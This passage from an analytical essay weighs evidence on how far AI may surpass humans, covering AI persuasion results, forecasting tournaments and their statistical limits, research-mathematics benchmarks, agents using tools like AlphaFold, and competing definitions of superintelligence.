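The AI shifted opinions about 40 per cent more than coached elite debaters did, so people were not close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations. This counts against the explanation given for the prediction, which was that people are already close to that limit.

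### Forecasting

AI systems caught up with human forecasters faster than the organisers of the main competitions expected. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate people in such tournaments. In early September AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, and people took third and fourth.

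Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a contest in which hundreds of entrants predicted outcomes such as the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The scoring rewarded forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

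The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hindustan Times notes that the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, says such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

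Luck matters too, because even a perfect forecaster scores badly on uncertain events. If an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22, where lower is better. On any single question, their scores differ by much more than 0.01, and the worse forecaster sometimes gets the better score. The better forecaster would need about 340 independent questions like this for their lead to reach twice its standard error.

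AI systems also seem worse at conditional forecasts, the kind that people making decisions most need. One example is predicting how a change in police funding would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these questions, and experts there think it still trails the top superforecasters.

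AI matching the best people at a task is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near the limit of how well it can be done. AI would also catch up if people were far below that limit, but it would then keep improving instead of leveling off. The results so far fit both possibilities.

In the Astral Codex Ten post on forecasting, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at about 70 per cent. His scale gives average people 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and perfect foresight 100. His three rough guesses at where AI might stop, by analogy with past improvements in forecasting and chess, are 56, 65 and 85. In his example, a betting market gives 50 per cent to something that later happens, and an AI at these levels would have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent on average. He admits much of this is guesswork, but it shows that a forecaster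 could be much better than every human and still be uncertain about most things.

### From narrow to broad

The strong conclusion also depends on a single system being good at many things, which AlphaFold never was. General models have moved quickly in that direction. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the 43 problems in a corrected version of the set. It later solved the remaining problem, which no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

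Mathematicians already knew the answers to those problems when they wrote them. The same model solved only two of the 68 unsolved Erdős problems in its official attempts. So a model can reach the top of a very hard test and still fail at most unsolved problems, which is some evidence that mathematics leaves plenty of room beyond what people or machines can do now. But a machine can check its own work in mathematics, so this is weaker evidence about subjects where nobody can.

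General models can use specialist programs instead of learning every skill themselves. The coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* predicted protein structures badly when they couldn't use specialised networks, but a general agent could run AlphaFold, as a biologist does. This agent would have AlphaFold's ability as well as its own, which answers much of the worry that training a network on many tasks makes it worse at each. If nobody had built a specialist program for a task, the agent would have to collect data and train one, which is how people solved the protein problem. Legg said in December 2025 that AI systems were still poor at learning new skills over a long period, as someone does in a new job, though he expected this to improve within years.

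The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that computers always had superhuman speed and memory, and lacked only language, concepts and the ability to recognise patterns. Now that they have roughly human ability at those, he thinks the combination is superhuman. He says a model can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once. Smith accepts that AI is still worse than people at some things, but points out that people are worse than some animals at some things and we still consider people intelligent.

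Bostrom uses "superintelligence" only for a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field that interests them, while Smith requires only that the combination can do mental work no person can do. The claim is probably true by Smith's definition, but that definition makes it much closer to the weak conclusion than to the strong one.

Smith also suggests that AI may never become much better than people at taste, intuition and judgement, because people may already be near the theoretical maximum. He says the mathematician Terence Tao is extraordinary at mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith gives little evidence for this possibility, and choosing where to have lunch is a poor test because there is no agreed right answer.

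Forecasting is a better test, since judgement matters there and the outcome shows who was right. Telling the Future still rates AI's judgement as generally worse than a person's. But its author now thinks judgement matters less than he once believed, because human forecasters often use it in place of research that would take too long. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, the start-up's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. The system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it has less need to guess.
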